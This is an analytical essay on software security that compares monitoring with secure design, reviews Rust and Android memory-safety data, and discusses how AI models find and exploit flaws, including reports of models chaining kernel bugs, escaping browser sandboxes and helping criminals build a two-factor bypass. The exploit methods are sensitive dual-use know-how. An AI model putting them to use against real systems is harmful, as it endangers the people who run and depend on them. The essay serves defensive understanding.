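The intruders' times have fallen quickly. The hand-off that now takes 22 seconds took more than eight hours in 2022. It is so short now because the group that breaks in often installs the next group's tools at the same time. CrowdStrike's average was 65% faster than in 2024, and its fastest case took 27 seconds. According to Palo Alto Networks' press release, reposted by KBI.Media as *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), the 72 minutes refers to the fastest quarter of intrusions, down from 285 minutes a year earlier.

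Detection is improving in some places and getting worse in others. Kutscher's median rose from 11 days to 14, but the share of organisations that found the intrusion themselves rose from 43% to 52%. Sophos's median fell to three days, partly because attackers moved faster, but also because defenders reacted faster, particularly where an outside firm monitored the network for them.

The 14-day and 29-minute figures describe different sets of victims, so dividing one by the other does not show that defenders are 700 times too slow. The companies also see mainly the break-ins that were serious enough for someone to call them, and because they sell monitoring, they benefit from alarming figures. Even so, the shortest of these medians is days long, while the attackers' steps take minutes or hours. In many of Palo Alto Networks' cases, the evidence was already in the logs, but the victim's staff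 lost the early minutes piecing it together from separate systems; many organisations run 50 or more security products.

Most of these intruders were people using ordinary automation. Palo Alto Networks credits AI with speeding up attacks, but Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports that AI made no meaningful difference in 2025 beyond phishing and other scams. Kutscher likewise blames the vast majority of intrusions on basic human and organisational failures. If that's right, the table shows roughly what human criminals can do, and an AI attacker would probably be faster.

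Kutscher's advice shows how speed and false alarms make each other worse. He tells defenders to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, because the hand-off takes seconds, and to rely less on lists of known attacks and more on detecting unusual behaviour, because attackers keep changing their tools. Both recommendations make sense, but the first adds urgent alarms that a busy team might otherwise have left for later, and the second favours the kind of detector that did worst in Axelsson's comparison. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper on the base-rate problem, offers a compromise in which the defender follows a waiting-time policy and does not act on every alarm, but a 22-second hand-off leaves very little time to wait.

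### Hard barriers and friction

Some protections, such as address randomisation, fall between design and monitoring. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic reported on the model's attempts to find and exploit flaws in widely used software. They concluded that such protections may become considerably weaker if they work mainly through "friction rather than hard barriers", because a model run at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. In some cases the model wrote exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks.

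A friction-based protection makes an attack take more work, so it loses value as that work gets cheaper. A protection that adds three weeks of expert labour will deter most criminals, but if a model can do the same work overnight for $2,000, it will deter hardly anyone with a target worth more than that. A hard barrier keeps its value because an attacker can't get past it by doing more of the same work.

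Carlini and colleagues give two examples of hard barriers. One is W^X, a rule that a region of memory may be writable or executable but never both, so an attacker who writes instructions into memory can't run them there. The other is KASLR, which randomises the addresses of the kernel, the core of an operating system. KASLR is a surprising choice because it fails as soon as an address leaks. Their post describes Mythos Preview getting past it in Linux by using one flaw to read an address and another to overwrite the data there.

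The two descriptions fit together if a barrier's strength depends on what the attacker already has. When memory layout is randomised, an attacker who has only a flaw that writes to memory doesn't know where to write. If there are enough possible positions and a wrong guess crashes the machine, more effort won't help. An attacker who also has a flaw that reads memory can find the right position in one step. Randomisation therefore means an attack needs two bugs instead of one, which helps a lot if reading flaws are rare and very little if they are common.

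Carlini and colleagues used a model to find many memory errors in the Linux kernel, including a number that an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, the model had not turned any of them into a working remote attack, which their post attributes to Linux's layers of defence. It did build nearly a dozen working attacks for someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine, each combining two to four flaws. The remote failures are good evidence that layered barriers can hold against a strong attacker, although they show only what one model failed to do in the spring of 2026.

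A barrier also has to cover the code being attacked. In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found and exploited a 17-year-old overflow that let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server. A compiler feature that normally detects such overflows was switched on, but the version in use covered only functions with arrays of characters, and this array held integers. FreeBSD also did not randomise the kernel's position in memory. An administrator reading a list of the system's protections could easily have thought it was safe.

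Whether a protection is a hard barrier or friction therefore depends on both the kind of protection and how it is set up. In the table below, type checking means that the compiler rejects programs that treat one kind of data as another, such as a number as a memory address.

| Protection | Kind | What gets an attacker past it |
|---|---|---|
| Type checking | Hard barrier | A compiler error, or a flaw in code that switches the checks off |
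| W^X | Hard barrier against running new instructions | Reusing instructions that are already in memory |
| Sandbox | Hard barrier if the code enforcing it is sound | A flaw in that code |
| Address randomisation | Hard barrier until an address leaks, but friction where guesses are cheap | A leak, or enough guesses |
| Rate limit | Friction | Patience, or a large number of targets |

Sandboxes are the hardest to classify. A sandbox's rule is absolute, but the software that enforces it is often large and complicated. Mythos Preview combined four flaws into a browser attack that escaped two sandboxes. A sandbox with many flaws in its enforcing code behaves like the 30-bug layers in the breach model, while one with almost none is close to a true barrier. Even type checking has exceptions. Carlini and colleagues found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language,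 in code that had to bypass the language's checks to communicate with hardware.

Rate limits only slow an attacker down, but they can do so by a very large factor. If a service allows ten guesses an hour at a six-digit code, trying every code for one account takes more than 11 years. But across a million accounts, the same limit allows about ten correct guesses every hour, so it protects each customer fairly well without protecting the service as a whole. Lengthening the code to 20 digits would fix this, because an attacker guessing on all million accounts at once would then need about a billion years, on average, to get one code right.

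Friction and monitoring depend on each other. Delaying an attack helps only if defenders use the time to respond, and they can respond only if the attack takes long enough. An AI attacker that shortens the delay therefore also weakens monitoring, even if the monitoring hasn't changed.

### What monitoring can do that design cannot

A design guarantee covers only the rules somebody thought to write. If an attacker logs in with customer 7's password and downloads customer 7's files, every length and permission check passes, and a formal proof of the whole service would still hold. The only sign of trouble may be that customer 7 has never downloaded everything at once from another country. Axelsson lists stolen identities and insiders who abuse their privileges among the main things intrusion detection is meant to catch. These problems are common. Palo Alto Networks found that weaknesses in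 how organisations manage logins and access played a material role in nearly 90% of its investigations.

Monitoring can also catch attacks that use flaws nobody has foreseen, because it detects their effects. Someone who breaks in through an unknown flaw in a processor still has to do something with the access, such as copying a database or creating an account, and a defender can notice that without knowing how the intruder got in. Kutscher estimates that attackers now first exploit a flaw an average of seven days before its patch is released. Installing patches faster can't stop attacks that begin before the patch is released, so monitoring is one of the few defences left unless a design change has already removed that class of flaw.

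The most practical argument for monitoring is that a company can start this week. It can collect logs even from a 20-year-old accounting system that nobody will rewrite.

However, old equipment that is hard to redesign can be just as hard to monitor. Kutscher reports that espionage groups deliberately target routers and other devices at the edge of a network, and these devices usually can't run monitoring software. Some of these intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so the record of how the intruders got in was gone by the time anyone noticed them.

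### Can AI make monitoring fast enough?

AI may help most with the false alarms. If the company with a million events a day had an AI system read all 1,010 alarms first, and the system correctly judged 99% of both the real and the false ones, it would pass on 9.8 real alarms and 10 false ones a day. One person could investigate these in an afternoon. That accuracy is hardly superhuman, but it would bring the company close to the standard that Axelsson thought might be out of reach.

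Carlini and colleagues expect the number of incidents to rise beyond what most response teams can staff, and recommend using models to sort alerts, summarise events and search for intruders while people handle the decisions. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, found that AI was already helping to automate threat detection and work in the centres where companies watch their networks, although its overall effect was smaller on defence than on attack. Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier go further in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) and imagine networks that find and patch their own flaws, though they call this speculation. Such self-patching would be closer to hardening than to monitoring.

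The calculation assumes that the AI reader and the original detector make different mistakes. If both tend to mistake the same harmless activity, such as a nightly backup, for theft, far more than ten false alarms could get through. It also assumes that the attacker behaves like those in the tests. Axelsson noted that detection rates fell sharply when researchers tried the detectors of his day on unfamiliar attacks. A superhuman attacker could make this problem much worse, because defenders can only measure accuracy against attackers they have already seen.

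Faster reading also isn't enough if a person still has to approve the response, because 27 seconds is too short for someone to wake up and open a laptop. Sophos reports that attackers launch 88% of ransomware, which locks a victim's files for money, outside working hours. The response would have to be automatic, so every false alarm would do damage. An automatic system would lock out about a thousand legitimate users or processes a day without the second reader, and ten with it. A large company might accept ten lockouts a day on office laptops, but a hospital probably wouldn't accept them on its drug pumps.

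A bounds check is also an automatic response, but it avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whether a request is hostile. Hardening can also make monitoring alarms more reliable. When a bounds check fails or a permission check refuses a request, the program can log an event that normal use rarely produces, so a much larger share of those alarms is likely to be worth investigating.

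## How well has memory-safe code worked so far?

Bounds checks prevent over-long reads but not use-after-free, another common memory error, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it back to the system.

Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious memory-safety bug in Linux. When a server accepts a connection whose first packet carries certain rarely used options, the kernel moves its record of those options from the half-open connection to the finished one without copying it. It then frees the record while another processor core may still be reading it. An attacker who gets their own data into that memory at the right moment can influence what the kernel does next, and can retry if the timing fails. The attack needs no login. Anthropic says Claude wrote a version that takes complete control of servers listening for multipath TCP, a way of spreading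 one connection over several networks. The researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers reachable through multipath TCP.

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues credited Linux's layers of defence for Mythos Preview's failure to build a remote attack on the kernel. By the autumn a Claude model had built one, so the April result now looks like weaker evidence that those layers work.

### How Rust decides when to free memory

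In C, the programmer decides when to free memory, and the language doesn't check that decision. In Rust, every piece of data has one owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the data automatically when the owner goes out of use. Other code can borrow the data, but only if the compiler can work out that the borrowing ends before the owner frees it. Here is the download service again, with a mistake in it:

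```rust
let data = load_file(file_id);   // data owns the file's bytes
let view = &data;                // view borrows them
drop(data);                      // error: data is still borrowed
send_bytes(c, view);             // view is used here
```

The third line would free the file while `view` still refers to it, so the compiler rejects the program. A C program with the same mistake compiles, and it may pass its tests too, because freed memory often keeps its old contents for a while.

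Rust also allows a piece of data to have either many readers or one writer at a time. When a list runs out of room, it may move to a larger stretch of memory and free the old one. Code that still used an element's old address would then be reading freed memory. The rule prevents this by stopping a program from adding to a list while other code is borrowing from it.

Sometimes the compiler can't determine which part of a program will finish with the data last, as when two processor cores share it. Rust programs then usually count the users and free the memory when the count reaches zero. The four-line fix for the Linux flaw has a similar effect, because it makes the kernel wait until every reader is done. Safe Rust would have required something like this from the start. But kernel programmers often want a faster method than counting, and building one takes unsafe code, in which the programmer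 is responsible for some of the checks the compiler normally does. A Rust version of the same kernel code could therefore have contained the same flaw.

For lengths, Rust offers two kinds of check:

```rust
let part = &data[..length];      // halts if length is too large
let part = data.get(..length);   // returns None if length is too large
```

Kayssel's *Rust Security Code Review* points out that a halt can take down the service, so a careful programmer would use the second form and refuse the request.

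### What happened at Android

The best field evidence comes from Android, Google's phone operating system, where programmers have been shifting new code away from C and C++ for several years.

| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android's vulnerabilities | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | Google |
| 2020 and 2021 | above 70% | Vander Stoep |
| 2022 and 2023 | below 70% | Vander Stoep |
| 2024 | 24% | Google |
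| 2025 | below 20% | Vander Stoep |

The figures for 2019 and 2024 come from Google (2024), and the rest come from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), an update by a member of Google's Android team. The 70% line is roughly the share that Microsoft (2019) reported for its own products. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025).

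Google achieved this mostly without rewriting old code, because the number of flaws depends on how fast new ones are added as well as how fast old ones are fixed. If a system has 1,000 undiscovered memory errors, and each year its engineers find and fix a fifth of them while new code adds 200, the total stays at 1,000. If all new code is memory-safe, no new errors are added, and the total falls to 800 after one year and about 330 after five. The old code is still in C, but it gets safer as engineers fix it.

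Vander Stoep also compares the rates of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Rust and in C and C++. Google has found one potential vulnerability of this kind in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++.

The switch may also have saved money. In 2025, Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and engineers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. If so, the switch would raise the attacker's cost, *A*, while lowering the defender's, *D*. The saving applies only to new code, though, because rewriting existing code means paying for the same work again.

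### How far to trust the comparison

Chance cannot explain a gap this large, even though the rate is based on a single flaw. If flaws turn up at random, finding one in 5 million lines is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million lines, which is still around 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

A bigger worry is that people have been searching the C and C++ code for much longer, and that Google did not assign components to languages at random. The teams that chose Rust may have been more careful, or had easier jobs. But if Rust code had as many memory errors as C, those 5 million lines would contain about 5,000, and everyone who has looked would have missed all but one. The true error rate in C could easily be 100 times that in Rust, rather than 5,000 times, but Rust would still have removed most of these errors.

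The yearly shares are harder to interpret because Android's code also includes Java and Kotlin, two other memory-safe languages, and Google improved its testing and runtime protections over the same period.

The falling share of memory errors is also weak evidence about the flaws that remain. If 223 memory errors were 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, there were about 70 of other kinds that year. If nearly 50 memory errors were 24% of the total in 2024, there were nearly 160 of other kinds. So the number of other vulnerabilities may have more than doubled. Rust didn't necessarily cause the increase. Researchers may have started looking for other flaws once memory errors became scarce, and an attacker would do the same.

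All of these numbers count what people found with the tools of 2019 to 2025. Hackaday reports that in October 2026 OpenAI ran an automated search of the Linux kernel with an unreleased model specialised in security. Although people had been reviewing that kernel for decades, the search produced 948 working attacks that give an ordinary account full control of a desktop Linux system, at roughly $1,279 each. Android runs on Linux too, and Vander Stoep was still describing the first Rust driver in its kernel in late 2025. OpenAI's attacks were for desktop computers and might not work on a phone, but they suggest that old C code contains far more usable flaws than have been recorded.

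Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, estimated in a talk quoted by SoylentNews that Rust would remove about 60% of the kernel's bugs. He wants programmers to use Rust for new parts of the kernel and leave the existing C alone, so under his plan the flaws in the old code will remain until people find and fix them.

For a new component, the benefit could be large even against a very strong attacker. At Google's historical rate, a 100,000-line C++ component at a boundary the attacker has to cross would start with about 100 memory errors. An attacker who finds each with probability 0.2 would almost certainly find at least one. A Rust version would contain only about one error even if it had 50 times as many as Google's rate for Rust suggests, and the same attacker would have a 20% chance of finding it. That is close to the "few flaws left" case in which adding more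 layers starts to help.

### Protecting old C code in hardware

Most existing C code will stay in C for years, so chip designers have tried to make the processor catch its memory errors. CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, replaces ordinary memory addresses with capabilities. A capability contains an address, the range of memory it may reach and what the program may do there. A hidden tag marks it as genuine. A program can shrink a capability's range but can't enlarge it. If a program tries to make a capability from ordinary numbers, the result lacks the tag and can't be used to access memory.

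On such a processor, the download service's `load_file` would return a capability for exactly 200 bytes, and an attempt to read byte 201 would stop the program. The programmer would have to recompile the C code but could often leave most of it unchanged.

The range check alone doesn't stop a use-after-free, because the freed memory is still within the capability's range. The system also has to find and cancel old capabilities before it reuses the memory. A range normally covers a whole object, so the check may miss an overflow from one field of a record into the next. CHERI hardware has so far consisted mainly of research boards and small embedded chips, so few attackers have had a reason to try to break it.

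TechRadar reports that Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement in September 2025 with the iPhone 17. It relies on memory tagging, in which the processor labels each small block of memory with one of 16 tags and checks that the address a program uses carries the same tag. When the program frees a block, the tag changes, so an old address normally stops working.

With 16 tags, though, a stale address has about a one in 16 chance of matching. A wrong guess crashes the program, or the whole device if it happens in the kernel, so repeated guessing works poorly against one careful victim. An attacker with a million targets might accept the crashes. If one lucky match were enough, a single try on each target would succeed about 62,500 times. Apple combines tagging with other measures, including memory allocation that keeps different types of data apart, so a real attack usually needs more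 than one lucky match. CHERI's range check doesn't depend on chance.

In the spring of 2026, a security company called Calif got past Apple's memory protection with help from Mythos Preview. *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (2026) quotes Calif describing this as the first public attack of its kind on Apple's M5 chip. The attack uses two flaws to go from an ordinary user account on a Mac to full control of the machine. It is "data-only", meaning it changes the kernel's data but not its instructions. According to VPNCentral's *Researchers build first public macOS kernel exploit on Apple M5*, one researcher found the flaws on 25 April, two others joined him, and the attack worked by 1 May.

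Calif says the model helped find the flaws and assisted throughout. Nobody ran the same project without it, so the speed could be due to the model, the skill of the three people, or both. The attacker must also already be able to run code on the Mac. Still, Apple designed the protection against this kind of attack, and a small team beat it in under a week, eight months after its launch. One success isn't enough to judge whether the protection is worth having, because we don't know how many other flaws the tags made useless, but defenders shouldn't treat memory tagging as a hard barrier.

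### Where Rust's guarantee leaks

Some jobs are impossible under Rust's normal rules. For example, a program that controls hardware has to write to particular memory addresses, and the compiler cannot check whether they are the right ones. Rust therefore lets programmers mark a block of code `unsafe`, and inside it they can access memory at raw addresses and call functions written in C.

The flaw that Mythos Preview found in a memory-safe virtual machine monitor was in code of this sort. A virtual machine monitor lets several customers share one computer as if each had their own, and most of the public cloud depends on it. Carlini and colleagues did not name the product, because its makers had not yet fixed the flaw, but they said the product was in production use. The flaw let a hostile customer write into the memory of the program that was supposed to contain them. Crashing that program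 would have been easy, but the model tried to use the flaw for something more serious than a crash and failed.

Researchers had known for years that unsafe code was a weak point. In *RUDRA* (2021), Bae, Kim and colleagues introduced a program that looks for typical mistakes in such code. They scanned 43,000 Rust packages, then the whole public collection, in six and a half hours and found 264 new memory-safety bugs. They warned that one bug in any unsafe code, even in a library the program's author has never read, breaks the memory-safety guarantee for the whole program.

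That is about one bug for every 160 packages, but this rate can't fairly be compared with a count for C. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, explains that the two communities treat potential memory vulnerabilities differently. Rust programmers consider a library faulty if any safe program could cause a memory error by calling it, even if no such program exists. When a C library corrupts memory because a program called it incorrectly, the library's maintainers often blame the caller. By the Rust standard, a great many ordinary C functions would count as vulnerabilities.

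Yechan Bae, who led the earlier work, later joined Microsoft's FORGE Lab and used an AI system called Hyenas to examine Rust's standard library, which nearly every Rust program relies on. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports several memory-safety issues, some of which a program can trigger even if it contains no unsafe code of its own. Bae sorts them into three patterns of misplaced trust. The examples here are simplified illustrations, not the actual bugs.

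- **Trusting code not to panic.** A panic is Rust's way of halting after an error, and it normally frees whatever the program was using. Suppose a library function takes an item out of a list, runs a test that the caller supplied, and only then records that the item has moved. If the test panics, the cleanup may free the item twice.
- **Trusting user-provided implementations to be correct.** A caller's collection reports that it holds ten items, so the library reserves space for ten and skips further checks. If the collection then supplies 12, the last two land in memory that belongs to something else.
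- **Trusting the underlying system.** The library asks the operating system to fill a 100-byte space and believes the answer it gets back. If the answer is that 120 bytes arrived, the library may treat 20 bytes of unrelated memory as part of the result.

Rudra was already checking for the first two in 2021. Bae calls them familiar but still difficult, which is discouraging because the standard library gets more expert attention than almost any other Rust code. He writes that bugs at the boundary with the operating system are "now within reach".

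The compiler can be wrong as well. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) describes a flaw, reported in October 2026, in the part of the compiler that checks borrowing. A program can put a short-lived reference where it has declared that only long-lived data will be kept, and cleanup code that relies on this declaration then reads freed memory. In December, Anthropic published the results of asking Claude to prove that safe Rust code really is safe. Every step Claude couldn't prove pointed to a possible bug. *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports several dozen problems in the compiler. One of them lets a five-line program read freed memory, according to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026).

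Most attackers could do less with these discoveries than with the virtual machine flaw, even though they sound worse. Someone attacking the download service can send it file numbers and lengths but not Rust source code, so a compiler bug helps them only if the service's programmers happened to write the strange code that triggers it. The Rust project says that exploiting the 11-year-old bug takes deliberately malicious code. Exploiting a collection that reports the wrong size does too, unless hostile input can make an ordinary collection miscount. The compiler bugs matter much more when a company builds code from strangers and assumes that a package with no unsafe blocks can't corrupt memory. Exploiting the virtual machine flaw didn't require strange or malicious source code, because the attacker was a customer using the product.

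### Is a small unsafe part easy to check?

Supporters of Rust reply that unsafe code at least puts the danger in a small, clearly marked part of the program. About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 of 5 million lines, is inside unsafe blocks. A reviewer can find every block by searching for the word "unsafe", and a company that pays for AI bug-finding can spend most of its budget there. If the code were in C, all 5 million lines would need the same attention.

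The Android record supports this reply. If unsafe Rust were as prone to memory errors as C, those 200,000 lines would have produced about 200 errors, but Google has found only one. Vander Stoep isn't sure why the number is so low. He suggests that unsafe blocks get more scrutiny, that they leave most of Rust's checks on, and that programmers usually wrap them in a safe interface so reviewers can judge each one separately.

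But a reviewer has to read more than that 4%. An unsafe block that skips a bounds check may depend on a length that safe code calculated 50 lines earlier, and a mistake in that calculation is just as dangerous as one inside the block. One of the first Rust components in Linux, which displays a QR code when the kernel crashes, had a bug of this general type. Kroah-Hartman recalls that the code received a buffer and its size but never checked the size.

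The reviewer also needs to know what each unsafe operation requires. Cui, Mao and colleagues (2024) found that the standard library's descriptions of its unsafe functions were neither uniform nor complete. For Bae's first two patterns, the calling code that causes the problem may be written after the review, so the reviewer has to consider every possible caller. Human reviewers are bad at this, and an AI system that tries thousands of unusual callers may be better.

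The attacker can also search for `unsafe`, but this probably helps the attacker less than the defender. An attacker with enough copies of a good model could read all 5 million lines anyway, while a defender with a limited budget gains a lot from having to check only a fraction of them. This advantage disappears if nobody does the checking, which is a real danger for small libraries that one volunteer maintains.

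Google had a near-miss of its own when a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that reads image files, got through the company's first checks. Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, puts forbidden areas around large blocks of memory. The overflow hit one of these at runtime and caused a crash before it could damage anything. The crash report did not make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the engineers down, and Google has since fixed the reporting. Not every phone maker uses Scudo, and Google is still trying to make it compulsory.

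## Can AI find the logic flaws that memory safety leaves behind?

As memory errors become scarce in a program, attackers have more reason to look for logic flaws, such as the download service's missing permission check. Searching for logic flaws is harder to automate, because a program that has one usually keeps running normally.

### What a crash tells the searcher

The simplest automated search for memory errors is fuzzing, or sending a program huge numbers of generated inputs and waiting for it to crash. An over-long read often doesn't cause a crash, because there is usually other data next to the file in memory. Testers therefore build the program with AddressSanitizer, which puts forbidden zones around each piece of data and halts the program when it touches one. If the fuzzer then requests 5,000 bytes of a 200-byte file, it gets an error report, without needing any information about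 what the service is for.

The same fuzzer could repeatedly download another user's file without detecting a problem, because every reply has the right number of bytes in the right format. To recognize the flaw, a searcher has to know who is allowed to read the file.

Replacing the crash with another test takes some effort, as *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) illustrates. Its benchmark needs one kind of test for unauthorised reads and another for unauthorised changes. A tester can detect an unauthorised read by logging in as two different users and comparing the replies. A change to somebody else's data may leave no trace in the reply, so the benchmark checks the application's database, which an outside attacker can't do.

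Bug reports from language models need confirmation even more than those from fuzzers, because a model can describe a convincing flaw that doesn't exist. Carlini and colleagues gave ease of confirmation as one of four reasons for concentrating on memory errors when they tested Mythos Preview: "Tools like Address Sanitizer perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced 112 bug reports for Firefox, and all of them were real.

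The researchers had four reasons for looking for memory errors. The most important was that operating systems, browsers and other critical programs are mostly written in C and C++. The second was that experts audit this code so often that finding anything new in it is hard, which makes it a good test of a model. The third was that memory errors are easy to check, and the fourth was that the researchers had experience with memory corruption. Memory errors therefore dominate the early lists of AI discoveries partly because researchers had the models look for them.

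In *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?*, Jack Cable (2026) claims that nearly all the flaws AI models are finding belong to familiar classes. Cable worked on secure design at CISA and now runs a company that sells security for AI coding. He may be right about what the models can do, but a search that relies on crashes to confirm flaws would find mostly familiar ones anyway.

### Logic flaws that AI has found

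Carlini and colleagues also report many logic flaws. Some let a stranger become the administrator of a web application, or log in without the password or two-factor code. Others, in widely used cryptography libraries, let an attacker decrypt private traffic or forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

One of the logic flaws was in the Linux kernel, which by design exposed one of its own memory addresses to ordinary programs. A logic flaw can therefore defeat KASLR without an over-read.

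These results are hard to judge from outside. Anthropic makes the model, and its post gives neither the number of logic flaws found nor a false alarm rate. Almost all of the flaws were still unpatched in April 2026, so Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports, which will let others check later that it had those reports. Carlini and colleagues say the model reliably distinguishes what code is meant to do from what it actually does. But they also admit that they can't validate its reports of logic flaws as well as its reports of memory errors, which they could validate almost perfectly.

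A month later there was a case from actual crime. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a zero-day in a popular open-source, web-based tool for administering computers. The flaw let an attacker with a valid password skip two-factor authentication. The developer had written an exception into the code that trusted something it shouldn't have, and no memory error was involved.

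Google has high confidence that an AI model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the attack. Its evidence is the style of the attack script, which had tutorial-like comments and a severity score the model had apparently made up. That is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked for the code.

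Either way, it was the kind of flaw a model could plausibly find. The program contained both the rule (ask for a second code) and the exception that broke it, so a careful reader could see the contradiction without asking the developer. Google thinks the best models are good at spotting such contradictions but still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large companies. Some attackers have experimented with giving a model lessons from more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities, collected by a Chinese bug-reporting platform, to focus it on logic flaws.

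Duarte, Oke and Melo (2026) come closer to measuring this in *ABSENTIA*. They collected 30 published access-control flaws from 25 code repositories, each with the change that fixed it. Their system makes AI agents map every address the application responds to, and the code that handles it, before looking for missing checks. The agents found 19 of the 30 flaws. In 17 cases they flagged the vulnerable version and not the fixed one, which is better evidence that they understood the problem.

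However, a second model confirmed only 51% of everything the agents reported, whereas all 112 of the Firefox reports were real. Some of the other 49% may be real flaws that the second model misjudged, but someone would have to read them to find out. Duarte and colleagues also say that an agent without a map searches aimlessly and misses access-control flaws. So part of the difficulty is searching all of the code, which is easier to fix than a failure to understand it.

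An AI model can find a missing check without being told the rule by comparing similar pieces of code. If nine of the ten functions that return an invoice first check its owner, the tenth is suspicious. Older tools already worked this way, and *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) applies the idea to AI models, but counts a pattern only after the system has verified it. The method needs no access to the developers, but it will miss the worst case, in which all ten functions lack the check.

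### Is Copy Fail a logic flaw?

A Linux flaw called Copy Fail, made public in April 2026, is often described as a logic flaw that AI found in the kernel. It lets anyone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CISA soon listed it as a flaw attackers were already using.

*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) reports that a researcher and an AI tool found the flaw together. Taeyang Lee, of the security company Theori, suspected that the kernel might be passing its cached copies of read-only files to its encryption code in an unsafe way. He gave that observation to the tool, which examined the encryption code for about an hour and reported Copy Fail as its most serious result.

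The flaw came from three kernel changes made between 2011 and 2017. One encryption routine stored temporary data just past the end of its output, which was harmless until an optimisation put part of a cached file there. Im writes that each change was reasonable in isolation. The design assumed that every routine would write only within its own output, but nothing enforced that assumption and nobody had documented it.

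Im calls this a logic bug but also says the routine writes to memory it "does not own", which sounds like a memory error. CISA describes it as an incorrect transfer of a resource between spheres, which roughly means between parts of a system with different privileges. LinuxTeck's *Why Linux Kernel Developers Are Turning to Rust Now* reports that Kroah-Hartman counts it among the memory-safety problems Rust was designed to reduce.

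Copy Fail is therefore poor evidence that AI can find kernel flaws that involve no memory corruption. It is also unclear whether Rust would have prevented it. A simple bounds check might not have caught it, because the cached file was inside the area the kernel had marked as writable. Rust's rule separating readers from writers could have kept the file out of that area, but only if the code that assembled the area had followed the rule, and kernel code of this kind often needs unsafe blocks.

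### Logic flaws that one design can remove

Some logic flaws break a rule that is the same for every program, and engineers can eliminate those much as they eliminate memory errors. Injection is the best example. Suppose the download service lets customers search for a file by name, and builds its database command by joining pieces of text:

```python
db.run("SELECT * FROM files WHERE owner = 7 AND name = '" + name + "'")
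```

The quotation marks tell the database where the name begins and ends. If the customer's text contains a quotation mark of its own, the database may treat whatever follows as part of the command. A parameterised query avoids this by sending the command and the customer's text separately:

```python
db.run("SELECT * FROM files WHERE owner = ? AND name = ?", [user, name])
```

The database settles what the command means before it fills in the values, so no file name can change that meaning as long as the database software is correct. The remaining flaws are in commands that programmers still assemble from text. They do this, for instance, when customers can choose which column to sort by, because databases generally don't accept a column name as a parameter. A library can reduce these flaws by accepting only command text that appears in the program's own source code.

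Cross-site scripting is the same confusion in a web browser. If a customer gives a shared file a name that browsers read as program code, that code may run for everyone who views the file list, with their access to the site. Typed templates prevent this by giving plain text and trusted page code different types. The template converts plain text into harmless characters, and the compiler rejects a program that puts plain text where only trusted code may go. A programmer can still mark something as trusted by mistake, but a reviewer can search for these markings, as with Rust's unsafe blocks.

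Carlini and colleagues describe injection and cross-site scripting as similar in spirit to memory corruption. The comparison is good because it is never useful for a program to interpret a file name as a command.

Permission checks are only partly like this, because each service has its own rules, but requiring every request to pass some check still helps. Suppose 40 functions in the download service return customers' files, and programmers forget the check 2% of the time (an invented figure). The chance that at least one function is open to strangers is about 55%. If all 40 have to go through one component that denies access by default, a forgotten rule locks out a legitimate customer instead of silently letting strangers in. The customer's complaint then reveals the mistake, somewhat as a crash reveals a memory error. The component itself needs close scrutiny, because a mistake in it could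 expose every file at once.

Default-deny gives no protection against a rule that grants too much access. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested permission rules written by AI. When a model wrote the rules directly, 60% of those meant to limit access to an item's owner lacked the ownership condition and let other people in. Of the rules meant to depend on an item's status, 44% lacked the status condition. Such rules can pass every automatic syntax check, because a rule that lets all customers read all files is valid code.

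| Flaw | Design that removes it | Residual flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Parameterised queries | Commands still built by joining text |
| Cross-site scripting | Typed templates | Text that a programmer wrongly marks as trusted |
| Missing permission check | Default-deny authorisation | Code that reaches the files by another route |
| Wrong permission rule | None | The rule itself |

### When nobody has written the rule down

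Suppose the owner of the download service decides that customers who cancel may keep downloading for 30 days, and tells two engineers over lunch. One of them enters 90 instead. The code is tidy and includes the permission check, and nothing in the program contradicts the number. However intelligent an AI is, it can't work out the right number from the source code, because the code doesn't record the owner's decision.

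Cable sees this problem in code that AI writes. A permission check can look reasonable on its own and still break the company's business rules about which user may see what, because a model can't learn those rules from the programming language. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) gives a much cruder example from Lovable, an app-building service, where any user could read any other user's project. The remedy it proposes is to write such assumptions down, which suits Runtime Verification because it sells formal verification. But its description of the problem also fits Copy Fail.

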